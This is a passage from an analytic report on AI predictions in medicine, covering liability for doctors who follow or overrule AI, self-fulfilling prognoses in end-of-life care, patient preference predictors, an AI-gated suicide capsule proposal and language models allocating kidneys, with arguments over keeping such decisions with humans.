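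Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied this question with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system advised a physician on treatment and the patient came to harm. The versions differed in whether the system recommended standard or non-standard care and whether the physician accepted or rejected the advice.

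When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. They showed no comparable leniency toward physicians who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care. Accepting the system's advice was therefore either safer for the physician or about equally safe, which removes much of the legal reason to resist unusual advice.

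In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, some that the AI had missed the abnormality too, and some that the AI had found it. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

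| | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning fared clearly worse than one who worked without AI. A radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI fared about the same as one who worked without it, and the small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

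These attitudes could push a doctor towards accepting every warning. In the earlier example of an alert for aortic dissection, 499 of the 518 patients with an alert didn't have a dissection, so a doctor who dismissed an alert was nearly always right. But her correct dismissals would never reach a court. A jury would see only a patient with a torn aorta and a log showing that she had overruled the computer. She could protect herself by scanning all 518 patients, and few of the 499 without a dissection would be likely to sue.

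Some of that extra caution may be worthwhile for a disease as deadly as dissection. The threat of a lawsuit is much less helpful when the machine's output is reassuring. A doctor who agrees with a false all-clear faces no more blame than if she had worked alone, so she has no additional legal incentive to check again, even though automation bias may be strongest in these cases.

Participants were less likely to side with the patient when they learned the AI's error rates. In the brain bleed case, when the radiologist had overruled the AI, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% if participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. When the radiologist had agreed with the AI's all-clear, the share fell from 50.0% to 34.0% if they learned that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong. The effects were smaller in the cancer case. A doctor with good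 reasons for ignoring an unreliable alert might therefore persuade a jury, if someone had measured the false alarm rate and the court allowed the evidence.

Participants in both experiments read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also never reach a verdict. But a doctor's behaviour may depend more on what she expects a jury to do than on what it actually does.

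### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes and received much of the blame, but Elish points out that automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand.

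A hospital could make a doctor answerable for a machine's mistakes simply by naming her as the safeguard, even though she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If the machine is much more accurate than she is, she will usually be wrong to overrule it unless she has information it lacks, and a mistaken override will be logged and count against her. The clinicians named on Nolla's prescriptions have even less control, since most of those prescriptions may eventually go out without any physician seeing them.

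Elish's argument applies only when a person lacked the time, information or authority to do anything but agree. If the doctor treating the woman with chest pain had time to look at the patient's legs and didn't, she had real control over the outcome and it is fair to hold her responsible. None of the rules on human review described here requires a court or regulator to find out whether a doctor had that control, although Article 14 and the FDA's fourth criterion at least require manufacturers to give her some means of it.

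The company that makes the software can also be liable. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician. But Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, says the company's contract with Utah doesn't make clear who is accountable if a prescribing error injures a patient. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer for harm from a defect without proving negligence. The patient must still normally prove that the software was defective, and a single wrong diagnosis may not be enough to do so. The patient can also sue the doctor under national law.

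## Machine predictions in decisions that may end a life

Machine predictions are unusually hard to check when doctors use them to decide whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, such as a ventilator. If doctors withdraw treatment because of a wrong prediction, the patient dies and the death seems to confirm the prediction. A wrong diagnosis is often corrected when the patient comes back. Some of these predictions already influence care, while others have only been proposed.

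| What the machine predicts | Who acts on it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Death within months, or a need for palliative care | Oncologists and palliative care teams | Tested in randomised trials, and in use at some hospitals |
| Recovery from coma after cardiac arrest | Intensive care doctors and the family | Doctors routinely use the underlying tests |
| The treatment an incapacitated patient would choose | Doctors and the family | Proposed |
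| Whether a person is mentally fit to choose death | Software that unlocks a capsule | Proposed |
| Who should receive a donor kidney | Nobody | Tested on invented patients |

### Predicted deaths that prompt a conversation

Palliative care aims to relieve seriously ill people's symptoms and improve their quality of life. According to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026), predicting death is the most studied use of machine learning in this field. The prediction is usually meant to prompt a conversation that doctors tend to put off.

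Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, tested such a system on 20,506 patients at nine cancer clinics, which began using it in random order. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months. If the risk was 10% or higher, the oncologist got a text message on the morning of the appointment as a reminder to discuss the illness and the patient's priorities. Oncologists could opt out of a reminder. They also received weekly emails comparing how often they and their colleagues had these conversations.

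Conversations took place at 3.4% of high-risk patients' visits before a clinic adopted the system and at 13.5% afterwards. Among patients who died, the share given chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The trial found no clear change in hospital deaths, intensive care or hospice use.

Of the 2,261 patients the model flagged, 35% had died by the end of the trial. Another 622 patients died without being flagged, accounting for 44% of all deaths. An oncologist who read the flag as a forecast of death would have been wrong about most flagged patients. These false alarms matter little when the flag only prompts a conversation that is appropriate at any stage of cancer. By the logic of the test threshold, a small risk is enough to justify an action that does little harm, but the same 10% risk of death would be far too low to justify stopping treatment.

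The trial can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the reminders and emails. Conversations also rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits among patients the model had not flagged, so comparison with colleagues probably contributed to the increase. In a later trial at the same cancer centre, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (2024), even the comparison group received the model's flags and text reminders. *Using the Translational Science Benefits Model* reports that conversations became significantly more common when clinicians and patients both received further messages.

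A system can also make deference the default. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers used a simple score of palliative care needs, rather than a mortality model, to select 562 patients with advanced cancer. In clinics randomly assigned to the new system, a coordinator phoned the patient to offer a palliative care visit unless the oncologist objected within 48 hours. Oncologists objected for only 31 of 296 patients, and 166 of the other 265 accepted the offer.

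In these clinics, 44% of patients had a palliative care visit within 12 weeks, compared with 8% elsewhere. Among patients who died, 6.5% had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% elsewhere. Survival was similar and quality of life did not measurably improve, though about half of the patients who had answered the first questionnaires did not complete a later one. An oncologist's silence doesn't show that she agreed with the referral or even read the notice. The patients still had to say yes, which is a much better safeguard.

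Mayo Clinic now uses a tool that looks for unmet palliative care needs among its hospital patients. *The AI ‘heat map’ driving Mayo’s palliative care expansion*, in Becker's, reports that a palliative care specialist monitors the output and considers staffing. The bedside doctor sees a prepared referral order and decides whether to send it. Clinicians were sceptical of recommendations when the palliative team had not first built a relationship with them. Bayesian Health (2026), which developed the tool with Mayo, says that an earlier version increased timely referrals by 44% and reduced 60-day readmissions by 25% in a randomised trial.

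*Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* describes a primary care trial in which specialists had more control. Each week they reviewed the 40 patients with the highest scores and could reject any of them for 90 days. None of these systems decides whether to withdraw treatment, though the conversations they prompt can lead to that decision.

### Who will wake up after a cardiac arrest

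Suppose the woman with chest pain went home with her clot, and her heart stopped two days later. Paramedics restarted it, but she is in a coma. Her doctors and family have to decide whether to continue treatment.

Guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before predicting the outcome, and then to combine several tests. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, used four tests: pupil and corneal reflexes, brain waves, the brain's response to stimulation of a nerve in the arm, and the blood level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release. Each has a cut-off beyond which doctors consider the result unfavourable.

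Software that combined these tests would have to learn from the records of earlier patients, many of whom died because doctors stopped treatment. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* (2023) reports that deaths from brain injury after cardiac arrest almost always followed such a decision. It also reports that doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was uncertain.

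Withdrawing treatment because of a model's prediction can make the model look more accurate than it is. In an invented example, a model marks 40 of 100 comatose patients as hopeless. Doctors withdraw treatment from all 40, and all die, so the model appears to have been right about every one, although four would have recovered with continued treatment. Of the other 60, who stay on treatment, 30 recover.

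| | In the hospital's records | If all 100 had stayed on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 40 marked hopeless | 40 (100%) | 36 (90%) |
| Patients who recover | 30 | 34 |
| Recovering patients whom the model marked hopeless | 0 of 30 (0%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |

The false-positive rate, in the last row, matters most here, and in the records it is zero. Nobody can pick out the four patients afterwards, because their files look like those of the other 36. If the hospital then trains a new model on these records, the model will learn that such patients always die, and doctors will have even more reason to follow it.

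A prediction of a poor outcome can become self-fulfilling if doctors withdraw treatment because of it, whether it comes from software or a doctor. *The semi-quantitative cardiac arrest brain ischemia (CABI) score for magnetic resonance imaging* (2025) tested a score for brain scans on 90 patients. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 63 of them, nearly always because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The typical scan took place five days after the arrest and the typical withdrawal about a day later, so the scan probably influenced many decisions. A score can look accurate in such a group partly because doctors withdrew treatment after seeing the brain injury it measures.

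### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can do harm even if its original predictions were correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary clinic that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer. The clinic uses a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic withholds the treatment from the patients it would help most.

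Invented figures show how the harm can go unnoticed. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. Of 100 with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive either way. The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, yet the model's area under the curve rises from 0.65 to 0.75. A hospital that monitored only this measure would conclude that the model had improved.

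Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual percentages, would reveal a problem here, because the model predicted that 40% of the first group would survive and only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on its predictions, it has not changed patients' outcomes and so was no use for the decision.

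Good calibration is therefore not reassuring in the coma example. If doctors had been withdrawing treatment from such patients for years, a model trained on the records would predict certain death. Doctors would withdraw treatment again, the patients would all die, and the predictions would match the outcomes perfectly. The model would have added no new harm, but it would have made the doctors' earlier mistake seem scientifically supported.

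### Studies that can find the missing survivors

The most direct way to find out who would recover is to follow patients whose treatment continues. Goetze and colleagues studied 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest, excluding anyone whose treatment had stopped within the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning no worse than a moderate disability.

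Single tests were sometimes badly wrong in the first week. Of the patients who later did well, 5 of 29 had lacked the eye reflexes and 2 of 19 had shown a highly malignant brain-wave pattern. By two weeks, the figures were 1 of 33 and 0 of 20. One patient who recovered had two unfavourable results in the first week and none in the second. Withdrawing treatment after the first set of results would probably have killed that patient and made the prediction appear correct.

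No patient with two or more unfavourable results within 14 days had a good outcome. Only 16 patients had such results, so on these data alone up to about 20% of similar patients might still recover. Larger studies in South Korea, and in Italy where doctors did not withdraw treatment, also found no false positives when two tests agreed, which makes the rule much more credible. But the rule leaves most cases undecided. In Germany it identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who had a poor outcome.

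If a study excludes patients whose treatment ended early, those who remain may differ from those excluded. Goetze and colleagues found that 39 excluded patients had test results at least as bad as those of patients who did badly on continued treatment. It is therefore unlikely that many of the 39 would have recovered, assuming the tests mean the same thing in both groups. Even where nobody withdraws treatment, doctors may treat a patient less intensively if they think the case is hopeless.

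In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients who had died after withdrawal of treatment, organ failure or a further cardiac arrest. Usually three experts estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | All experts thought so |
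|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The widely quoted 64% includes any case in which even one expert gave the patient a 1% chance. The median estimate was below 1%, so four survivors among 40 is probably too many for a typical hospital. But the experts' estimates may be too low, because they knew the patients had died and had learned from the same kind of records, in which potential survivors are counted as deaths. The timing of withdrawals is a more concrete worry. When doctors withdrew treatment because of expected brain damage, half of the withdrawals came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest and a quarter within 37 hours.

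Researchers can also hide a prediction from the treating team until the outcome is known. This works for a new computer score, but hardly for tests that doctors already use every day. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025), the protocol for a treatment trial, assigns the prognosis to a doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received and who gives no advice about withdrawing life support. This keeps the comparison of treatments fair, but it doesn't prevent bias in evaluating the prognostic tests, because that doctor sees their results.

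A trial could test whether using a model increases deaths by randomly assigning patients to care with or without its predictions and comparing survival. If everyone in the comparison group stayed on treatment, 30 of every 100 patients would survive with the invented model, compared with 34 without it. A trial would need about 4,300 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The palliative care trials followed this pattern, but they tested reminders and referrals, so their results don't show whether withdrawing treatment because of a score is safe.

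### Guessing what the patient would have wanted

Even a perfectly accurate prognosis would not settle what to do if the woman in the coma may survive with a severe disability. In many legal systems, the question is then what she would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people leave no written instructions. Relatives therefore usually have to guess.

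Relatives often guess wrong. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review in which the error rate was about a third. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes relatives as no more reliable than chance, which seems too harsh, since random guesses on yes-or-no questions would be wrong half the time. But being right two-thirds of the time is not a high standard. If 80% of people in the woman's condition would refuse further treatment, a stranger who always guessed "refuse" would be right 80% of the time.

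Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a proposal in 2014. They wanted large surveys in which people would give their age, sex, religion, education, values and experience of illness, and say which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would compare an incapacitated patient with these people and estimate how likely the patient would be to make each choice. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), Rid and Wendler thought such a preference predictor could predict an average person's choices at least as accurately as relatives do.

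An average is little help for a patient with unusual views, so in 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, which would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own words. Annoni, in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, mentions emails, social media posts and health records as possible material. The model would then generate the answer the patient would probably have given.

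In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) presents a dilemma for this version. Suppose the woman once emailed her sister that she never wanted to live on a ventilator as their father had. The family can read that email, with its date and context, and doesn't need a model to imitate her. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but that answer will at best reflect what similar people want.

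The dilemma is less decisive if the evidence is spread over thousands of messages, none of which mentions ventilators. A model might find a pattern that her family would miss, but the family could not easily tell a real pattern from one the model had made up. A search tool that displayed the relevant messages would keep much of the benefit and let the family judge the pattern themselves.

Patients change their minds, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably. If a yes-or-no answer changes in 30% of cases, even a perfect record of patients' past wishes will match their present ones only 70% of the time, about as often as relatives guess correctly.

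Published work in 2025 and 2026 consists largely of arguments for and against these tools. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends the personalised version and cites the stress relatives suffer when they have to guess a patient's wishes. Nobody has yet shown whether AI predicts those wishes better or worse than relatives do. Researchers could ask healthy volunteers about imaginary illnesses and see whether a model or a relative predicted their answers more accurately. However, people facing a real illness often decide differently from how they answered a hypothetical question, and researchers cannot ask a patient in a coma what they want.

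*Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the position of the Italian intensive care society's ethics committee. The committee rejects the current form of a related proposal to infer patients' wishes from recorded consultations and online activity. A transcript leaves out tone of voice and pauses, and patients who know about the recording may speak less freely. Software might also give too little weight to a single clear request because it differs from everything the patient had said before. The committee also asks whom the doctor should believe if the software contradicts the family.

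### An avatar that unlocks a capsule

Philip Nitschke, who developed the Sarco capsule for assisted suicide, proposes having an AI avatar instead of a psychiatrist assess whether a person is mentally fit to choose death. If the person passed, the software would unlock the capsule for 24 hours. Unlike with a prognosis or a preference prediction, no doctor or relative would have to act on the result.

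*The ‘Sarco Suicide Pod’ and Beyond*, by van Kolfschooten, describes only one use of the capsule. A 64-year-old American woman died in it in Switzerland in 2024, and the authorities arrested the people involved, although assisted suicide is legal there. No AI was used, so her death provides no evidence that an avatar can assess mental capacity.

Doctors who assess capacity usually check whether a person can understand the relevant facts, apply them to her own situation, weigh them and express a choice. A language model could ask about all of this. It is much harder to notice that depression has distorted how she weighs the future, or that a relative is pressuring her, when her answers are fluent and consistent. Within the 24-hour window, a person who passes the assessment in the afternoon may also become confused or change her mind by the next morning.

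Repeated attempts would weaken the test further. If the avatar wrongly passes one in ten people who lack capacity, and each attempt is independent, a person without capacity who takes the test five times has a 41% chance of passing at least once. Applicants could also learn from each other which answers work. Developers could compare the avatar's judgements with those of several psychiatrists before anyone relied on it, but psychiatrists also disagree with one another. Nobody could re-examine a person who had died after being wrongly judged to have capacity.

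### Choosing who gets a kidney

When a scarce organ goes to one patient, another can die without it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), presented at a conference in June 2026, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues tested how language models make such choices. They gave nine models pairs of invented patients who needed the same kidney and compared the models' answers with those of people in earlier experiments.

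| How the patients differed | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Age, drinking and number of dependants | 14 pairs, 60 rounds per model | Models mostly agreed with people on age and drinking, but often not on dependants |
| Age, drinking and other illness | 28 pairs, 289 people, 30 rounds per model | People tended to put age first, and many models put drinking first |
| Contested combinations, such as crimes against dependants | 150 people, 30 answers per model | Most models went against the majority in several cases |

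In the second experiment, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while people sometimes preferred an older one if the younger was a heavy drinker who had also had cancer. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. In the contested cases, models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less to how long a patient had waited.

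The models' answers also rarely showed indecision. Across the 14 pairs in the first experiment, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models with available figures. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it far more often than any model did. Replacing the coin with options such as "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

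This comparison is not entirely fair, because a model that answers 60 times is still one decision-maker, and one person might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would also consult the same model repeatedly. If 60% of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients, the older patient would get it from 40 in 100 human decision-makers, but never from a model that always sided with the majority. Some people would call using the model fairer, because the result would no longer depend on who was on duty.

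The people in the experiments had no specified medical training, as Fetzer (2026) points out in *Who gets the kidney?*, although Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) contrasts the models with human doctors. The study therefore doesn't show that models choose worse than transplant specialists. It is also unclear whether a model should copy the public's preferences. Real allocation also depends on medical compatibility, logistics and regulations, which the invented cases left out. The nine models are now well behind the best.

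Training on human choices made the models more similar to people. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 76.7%, about the same as a simple decision tree's 77.6%. When flipping a coin was an option, the trained models began to use it, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

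## The argument that these decisions must stay with people

People who say that humans must decide when to stop life-sustaining treatment may mean any of three things. The woman with chest pain is now in a coma after her heart stopped. Her hospital could keep software out of the decision altogether. It could let her doctors and family read a machine's prediction and then decide. Or it could let the software decide unless somebody objects in time.

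Hardly anyone defends a complete ban. Two neurosurgeons come closest in a Fox News opinion piece opposing a proposed chatbot that would speak for an incapacitated patient. They write that they would never think it appropriate to ask a computer what to do in such a case, but they would welcome AI that took over their paperwork. Furlan and colleagues reject a related proposal, but only in its current form. In Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, thinks AI could help with prognosis. She is less optimistic about language models that judge mental capacity or guess what somebody would have wanted.

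Most official statements accept machine input but require a human decision. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address of 30 October, said some decisions must never be delegated, and decisions about life, freedom and the use of force need effective, informed and responsible human control. His examples were lists of suspects, border databases and weapons. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025), issued with Catholic medical associations, applies the same principle to all treatment decisions. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for a licensed physician to review every output before it affects care, though it allows AI to act alone in narrow tasks if humans remain accountable. The American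 Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* describes AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker.

The third arrangement, in which a machine decides and a human can veto, already exists for less serious decisions, such as the palliative care visits that went ahead unless an oncologist objected within 48 hours. None of these groups proposes it for stopping treatment. Philip Nitschke goes further with a capsule that would unlock on the software's assessment, with no doctor to veto it.

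The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made the best-known general case for human decisions in 1976. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his distinction between deciding, which is computation and can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgement. He wrote that however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025). When a reviewer, John McCarthy, took his book to mean that computers can't be made to reason as powerfully as people, Weizenbaum (1976) called this a misreading. His view fits the second position best, because it still lets a computer do the calculations that a person then uses.

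### Five arguments for a human decision

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Whether to stop treatment depends partly on what the patient cares about. A prognosis doesn't contain this. | No prognosis can settle the decision. |
| Answerability | Whoever stops treatment must be able to answer for it. Software can't. | A person must decide. |
| Hidden errors | Death can't be corrected, and it conceals a wrong prediction. Nobody should stake a life on a predictor whose errors stay hidden. | A machine's prediction should not end treatment. |
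| Understanding | Doctors owe the patient a decision by someone who understands dying. A machine doesn't. | A person must decide. |
| Owner's stake | The system's owner may gain from one result and be able to tilt the output unseen. Nobody in that position should control the decision. | The system should not have the final say. |

Machines already beat doctors in many diagnostic comparisons, so an argument that holds only when the machine is inaccurate may not last long. A useful test is whether each argument would still hold if the machine were more accurate than any doctor.

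### What the patient cares about

Brendel gives the example of a patient with less than a 5% chance of survival. She would see that figure differently in the victim of a violent assault than in someone with a long illness who says, "I've had a wonderful life", and doesn't want to go through it all again. A better machine might replace the 5% with 4.7%, but however accurate the prognosis became, clinicians could not decide from it alone which of the two patients to keep treating.

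However, it shows only that a prognosis is not enough, and a preference predictor is meant to supply what is missing. *Algorithmic care* (Batôt and Belli, 2025) replies that a statistical proxy can't fully represent a preference, which Peter Singer's ethics defines as what a person selects after careful, informed reflection. This would be a good reply if the woman could still reflect, but she is in a coma, and her sister's guess is also a proxy.

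The neurosurgeons give a better answer when they argue that a surrogate, the person who decides on the patient's behalf, has to exercise judgment as well as report the patient's wishes. Suppose the woman once wrote that she never wanted to live on a ventilator as her father had. He spent years on one, and her doctors are proposing two weeks. Somebody has to decide whether her words cover this. A model could offer an interpretation, possibly a good one, but accuracy alone can't settle whose interpretation should count.

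### Someone to answer for the death

Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that Leo XIV opposes legal personhood for AI because it could leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity". However accurate a machine became, it could not face the family of a patient it had misdiagnosed, explain itself under oath or lose a licence.

But a person can answer for a decision without making it. The clinician who sets the plan for UpDoc's insulin software is responsible for doses she never sees, and a hospital's directors could likewise accept responsibility for software that decides when to withdraw treatment. They could explain why they had bought it and how often it had been right, but not why treatment should have stopped for this particular woman, which is what her family would ask. The argument therefore supports a narrower requirement, that somebody who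 knows the case must be able to give their own reasons for the decision and must have been free to decide otherwise.

The World Medical Association's statement only partly reflects this. It places final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment on the physician in every case, but it also says liability should follow each party's role rather than fall on one party by default. If a physician had no real chance to disagree with the machine, holding her finally responsible would make her a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a decision she had little control over.

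### Mistakes that death conceals

The argument from hidden errors depends most on accuracy. If people knew that a machine's predictions of death were almost never wrong, they would have few hidden errors to fear. But that accuracy is hard to confirm, because a hospital that acts on a prediction can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

Studies in which treatment continues can provide that evidence, but they need many patients. The 16 German patients with two or more unfavourable test results were too few to rule out a recovery rate of about 20%. By the same calculation, about 370 patients whom a machine had marked as hopeless would all have to stay on treatment, and none recover, before the plausible rate fell below 1%. If a machine passed such a test in several countries, this argument would be much weaker.

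This argument also applies to doctors, whose predictions can likewise come true because they withdraw treatment. It is therefore mainly an argument against acting early on any unproven prediction, whoever makes it. Doctors do have the advantage of disagreeing with one another. Suppose that 400 patients at ten hospitals look hopeless, but 40 of them would recover with continued treatment. If one doctor in five keeps treating such patients, 80 stay on treatment and about eight recover, so the records show that the prediction can be wrong. If all ten hospitals follow the same program and withdraw treatment from all 400, none will recover and nobody will learn of the mistake.

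### Understanding and ownership

The fourth argument does not depend on how accurate the system is. Leo XIV says in his encyclical, and at greater length in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and do not judge good and evil. Even a system that made perfect forecasts would never have sat with a dying parent. However, some young intensive care doctors haven't either, and hospitals let them make these decisions.

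This argument may support human presence more than human authority. Brendel would want people around during an operation even if a robot performed it because it got better results. Similarly, somebody who understands dying should break the news to the family and stay with them, but it doesn't follow that the same person must choose the treatment. A patient might reasonably want the company of a kind nurse and the judgement of an accurate machine. The argument is more convincing where understanding would change the decision, as when a daughter says "do everything" because she is afraid her brothers will blame her.

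The argument about ownership concerns money. As the neurosurgeons point out, a program biased towards withdrawing life support could save Medicare money, while one biased towards expensive treatment could bring in revenue for a hospital. Accurate predictions don't prevent this, because two hospitals could use the same perfectly calibrated probabilities and still set different thresholds, with one program suggesting withdrawal when the chance of recovery is below 1% and the other when it is below 10%. A family that sees only the suggestion can't tell which threshold was used.

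Doctors have employers too, who can put financial pressure on them. In 2026 the AMA also adopted a policy to keep medical decisions in the hands of physicians and away from corporate interests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. The policy suggests that physicians are not immune to this pressure. Software is easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can submit the same record a thousand times and change only the patient's insurer, which no one can do with a doctor. This argument is therefore a good reason for independent audits and published cut-offs, but a weaker one for requiring a human decision, unless the software's owner refuses the audit.

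### The case for letting the machine decide

Human judgement has serious faults of its own. Nitschke defends his avatar partly by arguing that human assessments of capacity are inconsistent, and doctors are inconsistent outside psychiatry too. The experts who reviewed deaths after cardiac arrest often disagreed about whether a patient had even a 1% chance of recovery. Whether a patient stays on a ventilator may depend on who is on duty that week, yet people would be outraged if a hospital proposed to decide such cases by lottery.

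Consistency is not enough to answer this, however. Some of the language models in the kidney experiments always chose the lighter drinker, and if that rule is wrong, a consistent model applies it to every patient. The better remedy for inconsistency is probably to have more than one person assess each patient against written criteria. Software could help by flagging when a doctor's estimate is far from her colleagues' estimates for similar patients.

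The case against leaving these decisions to relatives is harder to answer. Relatives misjudge what the patient would want about a third of the time, and Annoni notes that they and the clinicians often suffer high levels of stress and moral distress. Brian Earp and colleagues hope their personalised predictor would serve patients' wishes better. If it did, a rule that left the decision to relatives would make some patients live, and others die, against their wishes, for the sake of a principle they may not share.

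How much better one predictor is than another depends on which mistakes each makes, as well as how many. Suppose 800 of 1,000 incapacitated patients would refuse further treatment and 200 would want it. A crude predictor always predicts refusal. Relatives are right two-thirds of the time with both kinds of patient.

| | Crude predictor | Relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment continues against the patient's wishes | 0 | 267 |
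| Treatment stops against the patient's wishes | 200 | 67 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | 333 |

The predictor is right far more often than relatives, but following it leads to the deaths of three times as many patients who wanted to live. On these figures, relatives are the better choice if wrongly stopping treatment is more than twice as bad as wrongly continuing it. A personalised predictor might do better than relatives on both rows, which would be a strong argument for using it, but nobody has shown that one does.

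Even a very good predictor might not respect the patient's autonomy, which is what its supporters usually want it to do. Annoni questions whether anyone can still respect the autonomy of a person who has lost the capacity to decide, and whether giving the person the treatment they preferred would be enough to do so. Even if the woman in the coma gets the care she would have chosen, she has not made the choice herself. He instead justifies predictors on the grounds that they can honour the patient's particular identity and relieve surrogates of some of their burden.

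On Annoni's view, a correct prediction is closer to a well-informed description of the patient than to an exercise of her self-determination, so a relative who overrules it is not necessarily overruling her. Her sister can study the prediction before deciding, and may feel less alone with the decision if it matches her own judgment. If it doesn't, it could add to her distress, as Furlan and colleagues fear, so a family should probably be able to decline the prediction.

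The last objection to human control is that refusing good advice can kill. Suppose doctors working alone would stop treatment for four patients in every 1,000 who would have recovered, and a machine's warnings could save three of them. A hospital that bans the machine on principle lets those three die. It can't excuse itself by saying that it only failed to act. In Singer's ethics, as Batôt and Belli explain, the bare difference between an act and an omission doesn't matter morally, and people are responsible for the foreseeable results of both.

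This argument seems decisive against a total ban. It is a weaker objection to a rule under which people decide after reading the machine's advice, since they can accept its warnings. But they may not, as happened with much of the sound advice in the CORA study and the Nairobi trial. Some patients will die because a person had the final say, and anyone who defends human decisions has to accept that or find a way to make good warnings harder to ignore.

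### A decision that is human in name only

A different problem arises when people accept too much of the machine's advice. In the experiments with planted errors, clinicians often followed wrong advice, and they have even less reason to resist a more accurate machine. If the doctor and the family nearly always do what the machine suggests, it is in effect making the decision and they are only approving it. Most of the five arguments would then count against an arrangement meant to satisfy them. Nobody would have weighed the patient's values, and the person who answers for the death would have no reasons of her own to give.

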